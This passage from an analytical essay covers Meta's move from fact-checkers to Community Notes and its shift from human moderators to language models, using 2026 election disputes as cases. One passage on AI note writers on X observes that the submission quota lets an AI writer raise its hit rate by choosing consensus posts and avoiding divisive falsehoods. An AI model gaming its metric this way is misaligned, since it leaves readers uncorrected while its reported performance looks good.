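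### The fact-checkers' reply

Fact-checkers and their allies replied that they had never censored anyone. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights group, told the Oversight Board that fact-checkers neither removed content nor punished accounts, and that Meta had always made the decisions about removal. The case that most angered Republicans supports this account. Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited the spread of a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter for a few hours while waiting for fact-checkers to assess it. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Zuckerberg later stopped the company from reducing a post's reach before fact-checkers had ruled on it.

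This is a good answer to the charge of censorship but only a partial answer to the charge of bias. Meta's own rules attached penalties to the ratings, so a checker who rated a post false could expect Meta to show it to fewer people. The checkers also chose which posts to examine, and a checker whose ratings are all correct can still favour one side by examining mostly the other side's posts. Zuckerberg gave no figures showing that this had happened. Meta had also exempted politicians' own speech from the programme, which removed some of the ratings most likely to cause a political row.

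### How the bridging algorithm works

Community Notes began at Twitter in January 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company, as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors rate one another's notes, and a bridging algorithm selects which ones everyone sees, favouring those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Meta built its version from X's published code.

*Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

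predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous this particular rater is. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. The program calculates them from past ratings alone, giving factors of the same sign to people who tend to like the same notes. In the United States, the factor closely follows politics, with negative values on the left. The product of the two factors is large when a rater and a note lean strongly the same way. The note intercept captures the remaining approval, so it estimates how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint.

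In an example with two notes and two raters, one rater has a factor of 1, the other has a factor of −1, and the overall mean and the rater intercepts are zero.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Rater at 1 | Rater at −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.10 + 0.8 = 0.90 | 0.10 − 0.8 = −0.70 | Hidden |
| Note B | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | Shown |

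Real ratings on X are 0, 0.5 or 1, so a prediction of −0.70 means a firm "not helpful". One camp loves Note A and the other hates it, while both find Note B fairly useful. In an ordinary vote, the result would depend on how many raters came from each camp. If four-fifths came from the first camp, Note A would average 0.58 and Note B 0.51, so the partisan note would win.

The intercept threshold for showing a note was originally 0.40, and Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that it was unchanged in November 2026. X now also requires a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and sets some further conditions. Note A fails both the intercept and factor requirements. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as unhelpful if its intercept is −0.08 or lower. Notes with intercepts between the two thresholds are labeled "Needs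 More Ratings" and stay hidden.

Much depends on how the program estimates the intercepts. It looks for the values that best fit about three million notes and one and a half million raters, but it penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. If it could explain some approval either by a note's quality or by shared politics, it leans towards politics. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

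note intercept = r × k / (k + 8.97),

where k is the number of real ratings and r is their average after subtracting the parts due to generosity and viewpoint. A note with r = 0.5 has an intercept of only 0.26 after ten ratings. It needs 36 to reach 0.40.

This is the kind of formula that Porter's engineers adopted, applied to people's opinions. Contributors use plenty of judgment when they rate a note, while engineers chose the threshold, the penalties and the number of dimensions. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X represents viewpoint by a single number because a more flexible model might overfit, mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real ones. The program can therefore represent only one main line of disagreement at a time.

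### What the studies of X have found

Few notes appear. Laprevotte puts the share at 9% on X, with an average delay of 26 hours after the post. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites another analysis that found an average delay of 65.7 hours. Professional fact-checkers are also slow. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared.

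The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. They work on Community Notes at X's parent company, but outside researchers did the study, which appeared in a medical journal. There are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so the figure may not hold for political claims.

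Attaching a note also slows a post's spread. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. If a post would have collected 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before the note, a 46% cut in the remaining 200 would prevent 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total.

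The contributors who write notes depend on the professional fact-checkers they were supposed to replace. The Oversight Board found that fact-checkers were among the most-cited sources in notes published on X, and concluded that reducing support for them would probably leave contributors with less to cite. Miller and colleagues mention research showing that notes on common false claims often build on professional fact-checks. Meta can end its contracts with fact-checkers and still benefit from their work as long as someone else pays for it.

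### Meta's own results

Meta began testing notes in March 2025 and closed the American fact-checking programme about three weeks later, when the first notes appeared in public. Growth was slow at first. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP in the Buenos Aires Times, reports that by September 2025 some 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes. Meta had published about 6% of them, or roughly 900 notes in five months across three of the world's largest social networks.

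A year later Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026. It also said it now labelled twice as many posts a day as the fact-checking programme had.

Community Notes mostly appear on different posts from the ones professional fact-checkers used to check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found a note on only 3.0% of them. On X the figure was 20.5%. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was much newer than X's and needed time. The posts AFP debunked aren't a neutral sample of falsehoods, and AFP was one of Meta's paid partners, but a gap this wide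 is hard to explain by one agency's choice of posts.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the vote and had a language model sort them by topic. About a quarter concerned American politics. Relatively few of these debunked claims by politicians, which the old programme had not allowed. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks.

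Stephan Mündges, who works for a network of European fact-checkers, makes a harsher comparison in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). Meta attached fact-checking labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025, against 50,000 notes in the United States over a longer period. Mündges attributes most of the gap to Meta's software, which found duplicates of debunked claims and labelled them automatically. The two numbers therefore measure different things, and the 49.3 million labels may come from far fewer human checks. Labelling duplicates still matters, because somebody who sees a false post is usually looking at a copy. Meta's current rules, *Community Notes*, replace this automatic labelling with a vote, in which enough contributors must agree before a note can spread to identical or nearly identical posts in the same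 app.

Notes also have milder effects. A "false" rating used to reduce a post's reach, but a note doesn't, and the author isn't penalized. Meta presumably intended this, since Zuckerberg had presented the change as a return to free expression.

### When AI writes the notes

X lets AI write Community Notes but has not automated the final vote on them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. Together, AI writers have raised the number of notes shown each day by 86%. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only notes written by people.

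The Community Writer is a chain of models. The first estimates which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that look weak. After a note goes to human raters, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

Raters still have the most important power, because no note reaches the public without human approval. But models now predict the raters' verdict at several points and act on the prediction, so people never see many of the drafts and only begin to judge others. Miller and colleagues argue, with some justification, that this saves volunteers' time. Of the ratings given to the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers.

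But the incentives may also discourage AI writers from addressing widely seen falsehoods that divide the camps. X lets an AI writer submit 50 notes a day if its hit rate is 10% and 500 if it is 20%, where the hit rate is the share of notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. An AI writer can therefore submit more notes if it chooses posts on which the camps will agree.

AI-written notes are good by the raters' standards. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but this comparison was unfair to the AI. X's rules made it wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings.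 When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

Raters from the left, centre and right all rated the AI's notes as helpful more often. In a version of the analysis that sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was about ten percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning ones. Raters also tended to describe the AI's notes as more neutrally worded and better sourced.

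On X, Grok now drafts about half of community notes, and it also cites community notes when users ask it to check a post. The human vote on these notes is the main safeguard against Grok confirming its own mistakes. Meta has told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to allow AI writers. Contributors may use AI for help, but a person must submit the note.

### The Oversight Board's advice on other countries

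In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to exclude when it expanded Community Notes outside the United States. Meta did not ask whether notes were better than fact-checking, and the Board did not evaluate the American programme. In its March 2026 opinion, the Board saw real promise in notes as a way to add information without suppressing speech, but doubted that they could deal with harmful misinformation on their own because so few appeared, and so late. During the riots that followed the 2024 killings in Southport, England, five prominent accounts on X that were spreading false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the violence, and only one of those posts received a note.

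The Board also thought the algorithm might work poorly in other societies. It learns whichever division best explains the ratings, which in some countries might be attitudes to a football star. Where a society has several important divisions, such as religion, language or caste, two groups that usually disagree may share a prejudice against a third. The algorithm could then treat their agreement on a false note about that third group as bridging their differences. The Board had limited evidence of this, mainly from India, but considered the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate.

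The Oversight Board advised Meta to stay out of countries in crisis or with a history of organised disinformation, and out of repressive countries until it could prove that contributors' identities were safe. In its June 2026 response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta agreed to implement the recommendation "in part" and promised to consider the Board's criteria. In September it began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have jailed critics. People there can sign up, but Meta shows no notes to the public during the test and has kept its fact-checkers for now. It intends to drop them in these countries once it is confident that notes work, and it has not said what result would lead it to keep them. Within a day, the Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to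 replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

### Is agreement across camps a fair test?

There is a good case that bridging is fair, because it gives each camp the same power to block a note and needs no list of trusted newsrooms of the kind that caused Facebook trouble in 2016. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) adds that the method can work from votes alone and that outsiders can reproduce its decisions on X from public code and data. A conservative who suspects X's algorithm of bias can download the ratings and check, which nobody could do with a fact-checker's choice of what to investigate.

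Meta has adopted the algorithm without this openness. It told the Oversight Board it planned to release data comparable to X's, including each note's ratings. As of November 2026, it had published only a page linking to about 40 recent notes, Mantzarlis found, and it declined to discuss its plans. Outsiders therefore have to trust Meta that the system is balanced, as they previously had to trust the fact-checkers.

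The main objection, which applies even to X's version, is that the formula can't distinguish an accurate note that one camp rejects from a partisan smear. Suppose one camp believes a false claim about an election, and a contributor writes an accurate note that links to the official count. Believers rate the note unhelpful and everyone else rates it helpful, so it gets a low intercept and a large factor, like Note A. A smear would get the same numbers, but a fact-checker could look up the count. Mündges calls this a veto for partisans over notes they dislike.

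Evidence from X suggests that the problem is common. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and 74% of those posts never displayed one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told the Board that roughly half of published notes concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often stayed hidden. The Board also considered a more favorable interpretation, that a strict threshold keeps out weak and partisan notes and protects the system's reputation.

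Some notes stay hidden because they received too few ratings, not because raters disagreed. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 hidden notes that met every main condition except the intercept of 0.40. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had, but many didn't get them because raters had moved on within a day. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its support is stronger, on several measures, than that of a number of notes X has already shown. On past data, this rule would have added nearly 36,000 notes, which raters judged about as helpful as the notes that X showed but the rule would have left hidden. A better formula could therefore recover some good notes without favouring either camp. It would not help with the election note, which fails because one camp rejects it.

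Bridging produces few false positives at the expense of many false negatives. That is defensible for a company that does not want to label true posts as false, and it also suits one that fears accusations. People whose posts were wrongly rated by a fact-checker had an organisation to blame, whereas readers don't know that anyone tried to correct a post if an accurate note fails to appear. If one camp shares more false claims than the other, an equal veto will also leave more of that camp's claims uncorrected.

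## Did replacing reviewers with language models free Meta from charges of bias?

With Community Notes, Meta moved one kind of decision from fact-checkers to ordinary users. It was also moving many more decisions from its staff and contractors to AI. In the autumn of 2026, Meta faced accusations of bias during elections in Brazil and the United States, and mostly answered that its systems had made mistakes.

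### Automating the risk reviews

For years, Meta's reviewers checked new features before launch for risks such as privacy violations, harm to children or the spread of toxic content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

Risk reviewers used to have to approve an update before it could reach users. Now the team building the product fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

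The change gave new discretion to engineers as well as to software. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable and thought automation could cut duplicated effort if people kept a check on it.

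Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. The documents showed Meta was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about users in the European Union, where the law is stricter, would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

The documented motive is speed. Meta's chief privacy officer for product told staff that the aim was to "simplify decision-making", and the company was competing with TikTok and OpenAI. NPR noted that employees heard about the change soon after Meta had ended fact-checking in the United States, while Zuckerberg was courting Trump. But nobody in NPR's report accused the risk reviewers of political bias, and Meta did not promise that software would be more neutral, so the case is weak evidence of pressure to look neutral. It matters more for what came next,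 because these reviewers had also examined changes to Meta's algorithms and safety features.

The automation itself soon drew political criticism. *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Democratic congressman Kevin Mullin raised it in a letter to Zuckerberg in August 2026.

### The plan of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced a similar change for the people who review posts. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors and introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently outperformed current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture, through which Facebook had hired the Trending Topics curators, as one of these vendors.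 People would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta wanted the share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that the one-half figure came from Meta itself. That headline overstates the plan, which was to automate 90% of reviews in some categories, not to replace 90% of the reviewers.

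The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that these included decisions on appeals. If the reviewers favored one side, the models may well have learned to do the same, so anyone who thought the reviewers were biased has some reason to suspect the models too.

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch may change the verdicts on borderline posts even though the written rules stay the same. In the neutrality audit of Grokipedia, DeepSeek and Claude were given the same instructions but judged the same articles very differently. With human reviewers, Meta would have to replace most of the workforce at once to make a change this large.

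### What Meta could fairly claim

Meta's main evidence comes from its own tests, in which its language models, on average, made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10% more of the real violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models reduced both false positives and false negatives. Changing the threshold for removal alone could not do that, so this would be a real improvement in judgment.

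According to the March announcement, the new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and cut user reports about accounts impersonating the most-copied celebrities by over 80%. In one case, the AI flagged a likely account theft after someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A person might have seen nothing wrong with each step on its own.

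Language models can also work in far more languages than the older systems. They are supposed to cope better with satire and new slang, which older classifiers often misread. They can also take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which would spare people some of the worst work. Meta argued that AI "helps us apply" human judgment more consistently across billions of posts. This is a reasonable argument, since human reviewers on strict quotas were not very consistent.

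All the specific results, however, concern scams, impersonation, solicitation and stolen accounts. Whether an advertisement is a scam usually has a definite answer. None of the published tests measured how the models handled political speech, where people disagree about the right answer.

### What an average leaves out

A system can make fewer mistakes overall but more about politics. Suppose that 1% of a million decisions concern political posts, and that reviewers get 5% of all decisions wrong. Suppose also that the models make fewer mistakes than the reviewers on ordinary posts but twice as many on political ones.

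| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 990,000 | 49,500 | 42,500 |
| Political posts | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The models make 13% fewer mistakes overall, exactly the improvement that Meta reported, but twice as many mistakes on political posts as reviewers do. An ordinary test could easily miss this increase. A random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about 100 political ones, of which reviewers would get about 5 wrong and the models about 10. Chance alone could produce that gap, so Meta would have to test a much larger number of political posts separately.

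An error rate alone is also not enough to rebut a charge of bias, because it doesn't show which side the mistakes affect. The rate would be the same whether the 1,000 political mistakes fell equally on two parties or 900 of them fell on one.

The same problem affects languages. A model may support a language but work badly in it, and in an average, good results in English can outweigh poor ones in other languages. Aswad and the Oversight Board's other co-chairs saw this risk when Meta announced the plan, and urged the company to publish test results showing how the models performed across different cultures and conflict zones. The 13% and 10% that Meta quoted to the press in June, and again in November, are averages with no such breakdown.

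If models make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1). A model's mistakes are also more consistent than people's. If one reviewer misunderstands a protest slogan, the next may recognise it, but a model that misunderstands it will probably do so wherever it appears.

### When the reviewers went home in 2020

Platforms had already tried working with few reviewers. In March 2020, Facebook, Google and Twitter sent their reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied on classifiers instead. YouTube's figures for the quarters before and after show the effect.

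| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals nearly doubled and successful appeals rose fourfold, so a removed video was about twice as likely to be reinstated. Most owners of wrongly removed videos probably never appealed, so the true error rate was higher than the reinstatement rate in both periods. The comparison is also imperfect because the change began two weeks before the first quarter ended and the pandemic changed what people posted.

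Facebook's removals for hate speech more than doubled, to 22.5 million, partly because it had extended its automated tools to more languages. Over the same period, its removals for child exploitation and for self-harm fell by at least 40% because it had too few people to make difficult decisions.

Facebook's successful appeals fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600 in the second. The company had too few people to hear appeals and left some unheard, so the drop is not evidence that its decisions became more accurate.

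The shortage continued after the emergency ended. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that, three years later, Facebook was still not fully reviewing everything users reported.

The classifiers of 2020 are a poor guide to the accuracy of language models in 2026, but they illustrate how automated mistakes can look political when nobody intends them to. In Syria, the platforms closed scores of accounts belonging to activists and journalists who were documenting possible war crimes. This could happen without anyone wanting to silence them, because videos of atrocities resemble the violent propaganda that classifiers look for, and few people were available to tell them apart.

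### Brazil's election

On 23 September 2026, less than two weeks before the first round of Brazil's presidential election, Meta briefly stopped President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign page from running advertisements. Martins (2026) reports in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that the company said some of the page's activities broke its rules but did not specify which activities or rules. Lula's party appealed, and Meta lifted the restriction.

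The same day, Meta took down an Instagram account called Revelando Brasil, which had just published a popular video about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and political scandals. Meta restored the account by mid-afternoon, after a public outcry. It apologised and said it had done so "after internal review", but did not say whether a person or a machine had removed the account.

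Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October by 47% to 45%. On 10 October Lula's campaign asked the Superior Electoral Court to act against Meta, accusing it of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to help Bolsonaro. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes some of the campaign's evidence. The campaign said that Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), an insult that Meta's automatic translation had turned into an endorsement, "future president". An error like that could easily come from the similarity between "presidiário" and "presidente".

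A judge gave Meta 48 hours to explain the alleged "algorithmic selectivity". According to Richter (2026), in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*, he noted that the events had taken place in an environment that only Meta controlled. The campaign's main difficulty was that it could see particular posts were doing badly, but only Meta could find out why.

On 15 October the court granted part of the campaign's request. It told Meta to adopt criteria that would guarantee neutrality between the candidates (Abrão, 2026, *TSE exige tratamento igualitário a Lula e Flávio nas redes da Meta*). The fine for disobeying was 500,000 reais a day, about $98,000, and within two days a majority of the court had backed the order, according to Agência Brasil's *Eleições* (2026). Correio do Povo expected the order to apply only to future conduct (*TSE deve confirmar ordem para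 Meta tratar candidatos com igualdade*). Such an order does not establish that Meta had favoured Bolsonaro.

Savarese (2026), in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, reports that Meta denied any political bias and blamed strict anti-fraud measures, legal compliance and two worldwide faults. One fault froze view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries, and the other disrupted one of Meta's advertising tools for a day. These claims were fairly specific, and a fault in over 100 countries is hard to explain as a plot against one candidate. But Meta's explanations did not account for everything in the complaint.

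Other evidence suggested unequal results but did not show that Meta intended them. Wallace cites a report in the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. According to the report's headline, engineers spoke of technical failures.

The court was not satisfied with Meta's first response, and on 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. If Meta failed, the daily fine would double to one million reais, according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock* (2026). Meta replied with a list of 17 measures. Both that article and Savarese's *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026) report that one measure was a promise to have a person review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising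 account within two hours.

In Brazil, Meta answered complaints about its automated systems by promising to bring people back, whereas in 2016 it had responded to complaints about its curators by leaving fewer decisions to people. The promise covered only the advertising accounts of presidential campaigns, so it would not have helped Revelando Brasil. Still, it suggests that Meta did not expect an assurance about its software to satisfy a court that demanded proof of equal treatment.

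Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that a company is neutral, though companies like to treat them that way. Both campaigns had a reason to complain whatever Meta did, and a system that makes many mistakes will give both of them something to complain about.

The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully complied with its orders. In particular, the company had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. The office also argued that technical faults were a less convincing explanation because the errors differed between the candidates.

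No one has published enough data to support that argument. If ten unrelated errors fell at random on two equally active campaigns, one or the other would receive at least eight of them about one time in nine. A campaign that posts or advertises more will run into more errors. To distinguish bias from chance, the court would need to know how many posts and advertisements each campaign published and how many of them Meta's systems wrongly restricted.

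The language models are not clearly to blame either. Jornal de Brasília's *Campanha de Lula acusa Meta de tentativa de interferência nas eleições* (2026) reports that Lula's advisers dated the first signs of interference to December 2025, three months before Meta announced its new systems. The Oversight Board (2026) attributed the problems with Lula's advertising accounts to over-enforcement of Meta's fraud policies. Meta says fraud is one of the areas where its new AI works best, but nobody has shown which system made these decisions. The Board thought the case should have gone to an internal team of expert reviewers.

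Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had brought a separate civil suit over the company's takedowns.

### No Kings and a Senate campaign

While the Brazilian case was in court, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against Trump. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. on 17 October, during a national day of events to encourage early voting. It returned after about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m. Common Cause, a voting rights group, called the suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship".

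Just after six, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the suspension was an error and that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently could trigger automated systems. The organisers replied that they had shared only a few updates and livestreams, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*. The next day Stone gave a different explanation, writing that Meta's network security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts.

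Both explanations may be partly true, since a tool like that can produce unusual activity, but the second made the first look like a guess. If Meta's staff needed a day to find out why a system had suspended a prominent account, they could hardly have caught the mistake in time. A suspicious observer could also conclude that the company was trying out excuses. Saying that the suspension was automated did little to reassure people when Meta could not immediately explain what the system had done.

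On either account, a system that monitors for unusual activity suspended No Kings. Nothing suggests that a language model read its posts and misjudged them, so the case shows more about missing human checks than about how well the new models review content, on which it offers little evidence. Meta's cross-check programme can send decisions about important organisations to a person before they take effect. The Oversight Board said it was unclear why No Kings was not on the programme's list.

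The last of the autumn's disputes came a week before the American midterm elections. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that Angie Nixon, a Democrat running for the Senate in Florida, lost an Instagram account aimed at Latino voters on the evening of 27 October, while her campaign was using it to post from a rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. Instagram cited its rules on "account integrity" and gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal. Meta restored the account by early the next morning and again blamed an error in its systems.

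A candidate with seven days left needs to know how fast somebody will answer, so the six-month deadline doesn't help, though it is generous for most users. Nixon was also a Senate candidate whose complaint made the national news, an advantage most people who lose their accounts don't have. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, who wrote in July that users with disabled accounts often cannot appeal, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". In March, Meta had said that people would keep handling these appeals.

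Lula, No Kings and Nixon are all on the left or opposed to Trump. But Bolsonaro's campaign had also complained, and similar things had happened to American conservatives before the switch to language models. In August 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Facebook had suspended a page run by Hillsdale College, a Christian college in Michigan, for nearly 100 hours, starting on the day the college launched a course criticising Marxism. Meta said then, too, that it had taken the page down in error, the second time that month it had given conservatives that explanation. Such errors have affected both sides, but no public record allows anyone to compare how often.

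### What employees told the Guardian

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, published by the Guardian on 25 November 2026, reports interviews with several unnamed Meta employees. They described moderation by "skeleton teams", some of which layoffs had cut by half or two-thirds. On several occasions, one employee had gone to raise a problem with a team and found that the whole team was gone. The employees said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. One said that Meta was trying to "gut all human reviewers", a remark Harrison Dupré also reports, and that mistakes were bound to follow.

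According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), the employees could not rule out that political considerations had influenced the design of Meta's systems, which combine language models with older algorithms and are hard for even staff to understand. One spoke of "thousands of levers and factors" that affect how posts rank, and one said AI offered "plausible deniability". As an example of a controversial decision that AI had helped obscure, the employees mentioned changes in late 2023 that sharply limited posts from people in Palestine.

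Meta called claims of political enforcement "baseless" and repeated its figures of 13% and 10%. On the Palestinian posts, it said it had commissioned an independent human rights review and was carrying out the recommendations, for example by sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. This remedy for mistakes about nuance depended on finding a moderator with the right knowledge.

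The testimony is strongest on staffing. Meta had itself said it would use fewer outside reviewers, and APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included jobs on its integrity teams. The complaints about accuracy match what insiders had told the Financial Times in June, when one said the models were removing or hiding harmless content and there was too little oversight. But those insiders are also anonymous, and some may be the same people who gave the testimony.

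The remark about deniability is much weaker evidence. It is one employee's opinion about what AI makes possible, and that employee may have known nothing about how executives reached the decision. A company can benefit from an excuse without having built the system to get one. Showing a motive would require evidence of a message or meeting in which managers gave deniability as a reason, and nobody has produced any.

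The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month. The increase fits the employees' story, but the group would also hear about more cases if it had become better known. The count also doesn't separate AI errors from human decisions and legal orders. Meta told the Guardian that most of the Brazilian takedowns complied with court orders or electoral rules.

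Deniability did not help Meta much. Its staff could say that nobody had chosen to restrict Lula or No Kings, and that may be true, but the Brazilian court threatened to fine the company, prosecutors sued it, and No Kings' supporters called the suspension censorship. This is roughly what the experiments on outrage would lead us to expect when critics already suspect a company of prejudice, and many of Meta's critics on the left had distrusted its politics since January 2025.

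### Cost, accuracy or politics?

The evidence for a financial motive is good. The Financial Times reported that the change would save billions of dollars a year, and its sources said Meta mainly wanted the money to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this. But it said it would use fewer vendors, and it was cutting jobs across the company. The new systems also covered scams, drugs, nudity, impersonation and fake sporting goods shops, which Meta would have had little reason to include if it only wanted to escape accusations of political bias.

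Meta says it replaced reviewers to improve accuracy, and its tests support this within their limits. Saving money is a compatible motive, since a system can both cost less and make fewer mistakes. The employees object to the speed of the change. If accuracy had been the only aim, Meta could have kept more reviewers on political and non-English cases until it had published results for them.

There is some evidence that Meta had a political motive, but most of it is circumstantial. Zuckerberg had called fact-checkers biased in January 2025 and had moved moderation staff partly to calm fears about their politics. But the language models arrived over a year later, and Meta did not accuse the reviewers they replaced of bias. In its March announcement, it mentioned bias only as something that testing should guard against in the AI. With Trending Topics, Facebook itself connected the change to the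 allegations of bias, whereas here a wish to look neutral is an inference, and a fairly weak one.

Meta used neutrality mainly as a defence after complaints arrived. Its spokespeople said that the same rules applied to everyone and that its systems did not distribute posts according to ideology. Google had defended its search results in a similar way in 2004, after automating them for other reasons. The Brazilian court went further than Google's critics could by ordering Meta to explain how its AI treated content about each candidate. Prosecutors said the company had still not done so.

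## Can a system treat both sides alike and still satisfy them?

Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to guarantee neutrality between two presidential candidates. A company that wants to obey such an order must first decide whether neutrality means equal treatment or equal outcomes, because equal treatment leads to equal outcomes only if both sides break the rules equally often.

### Two groups under one rule

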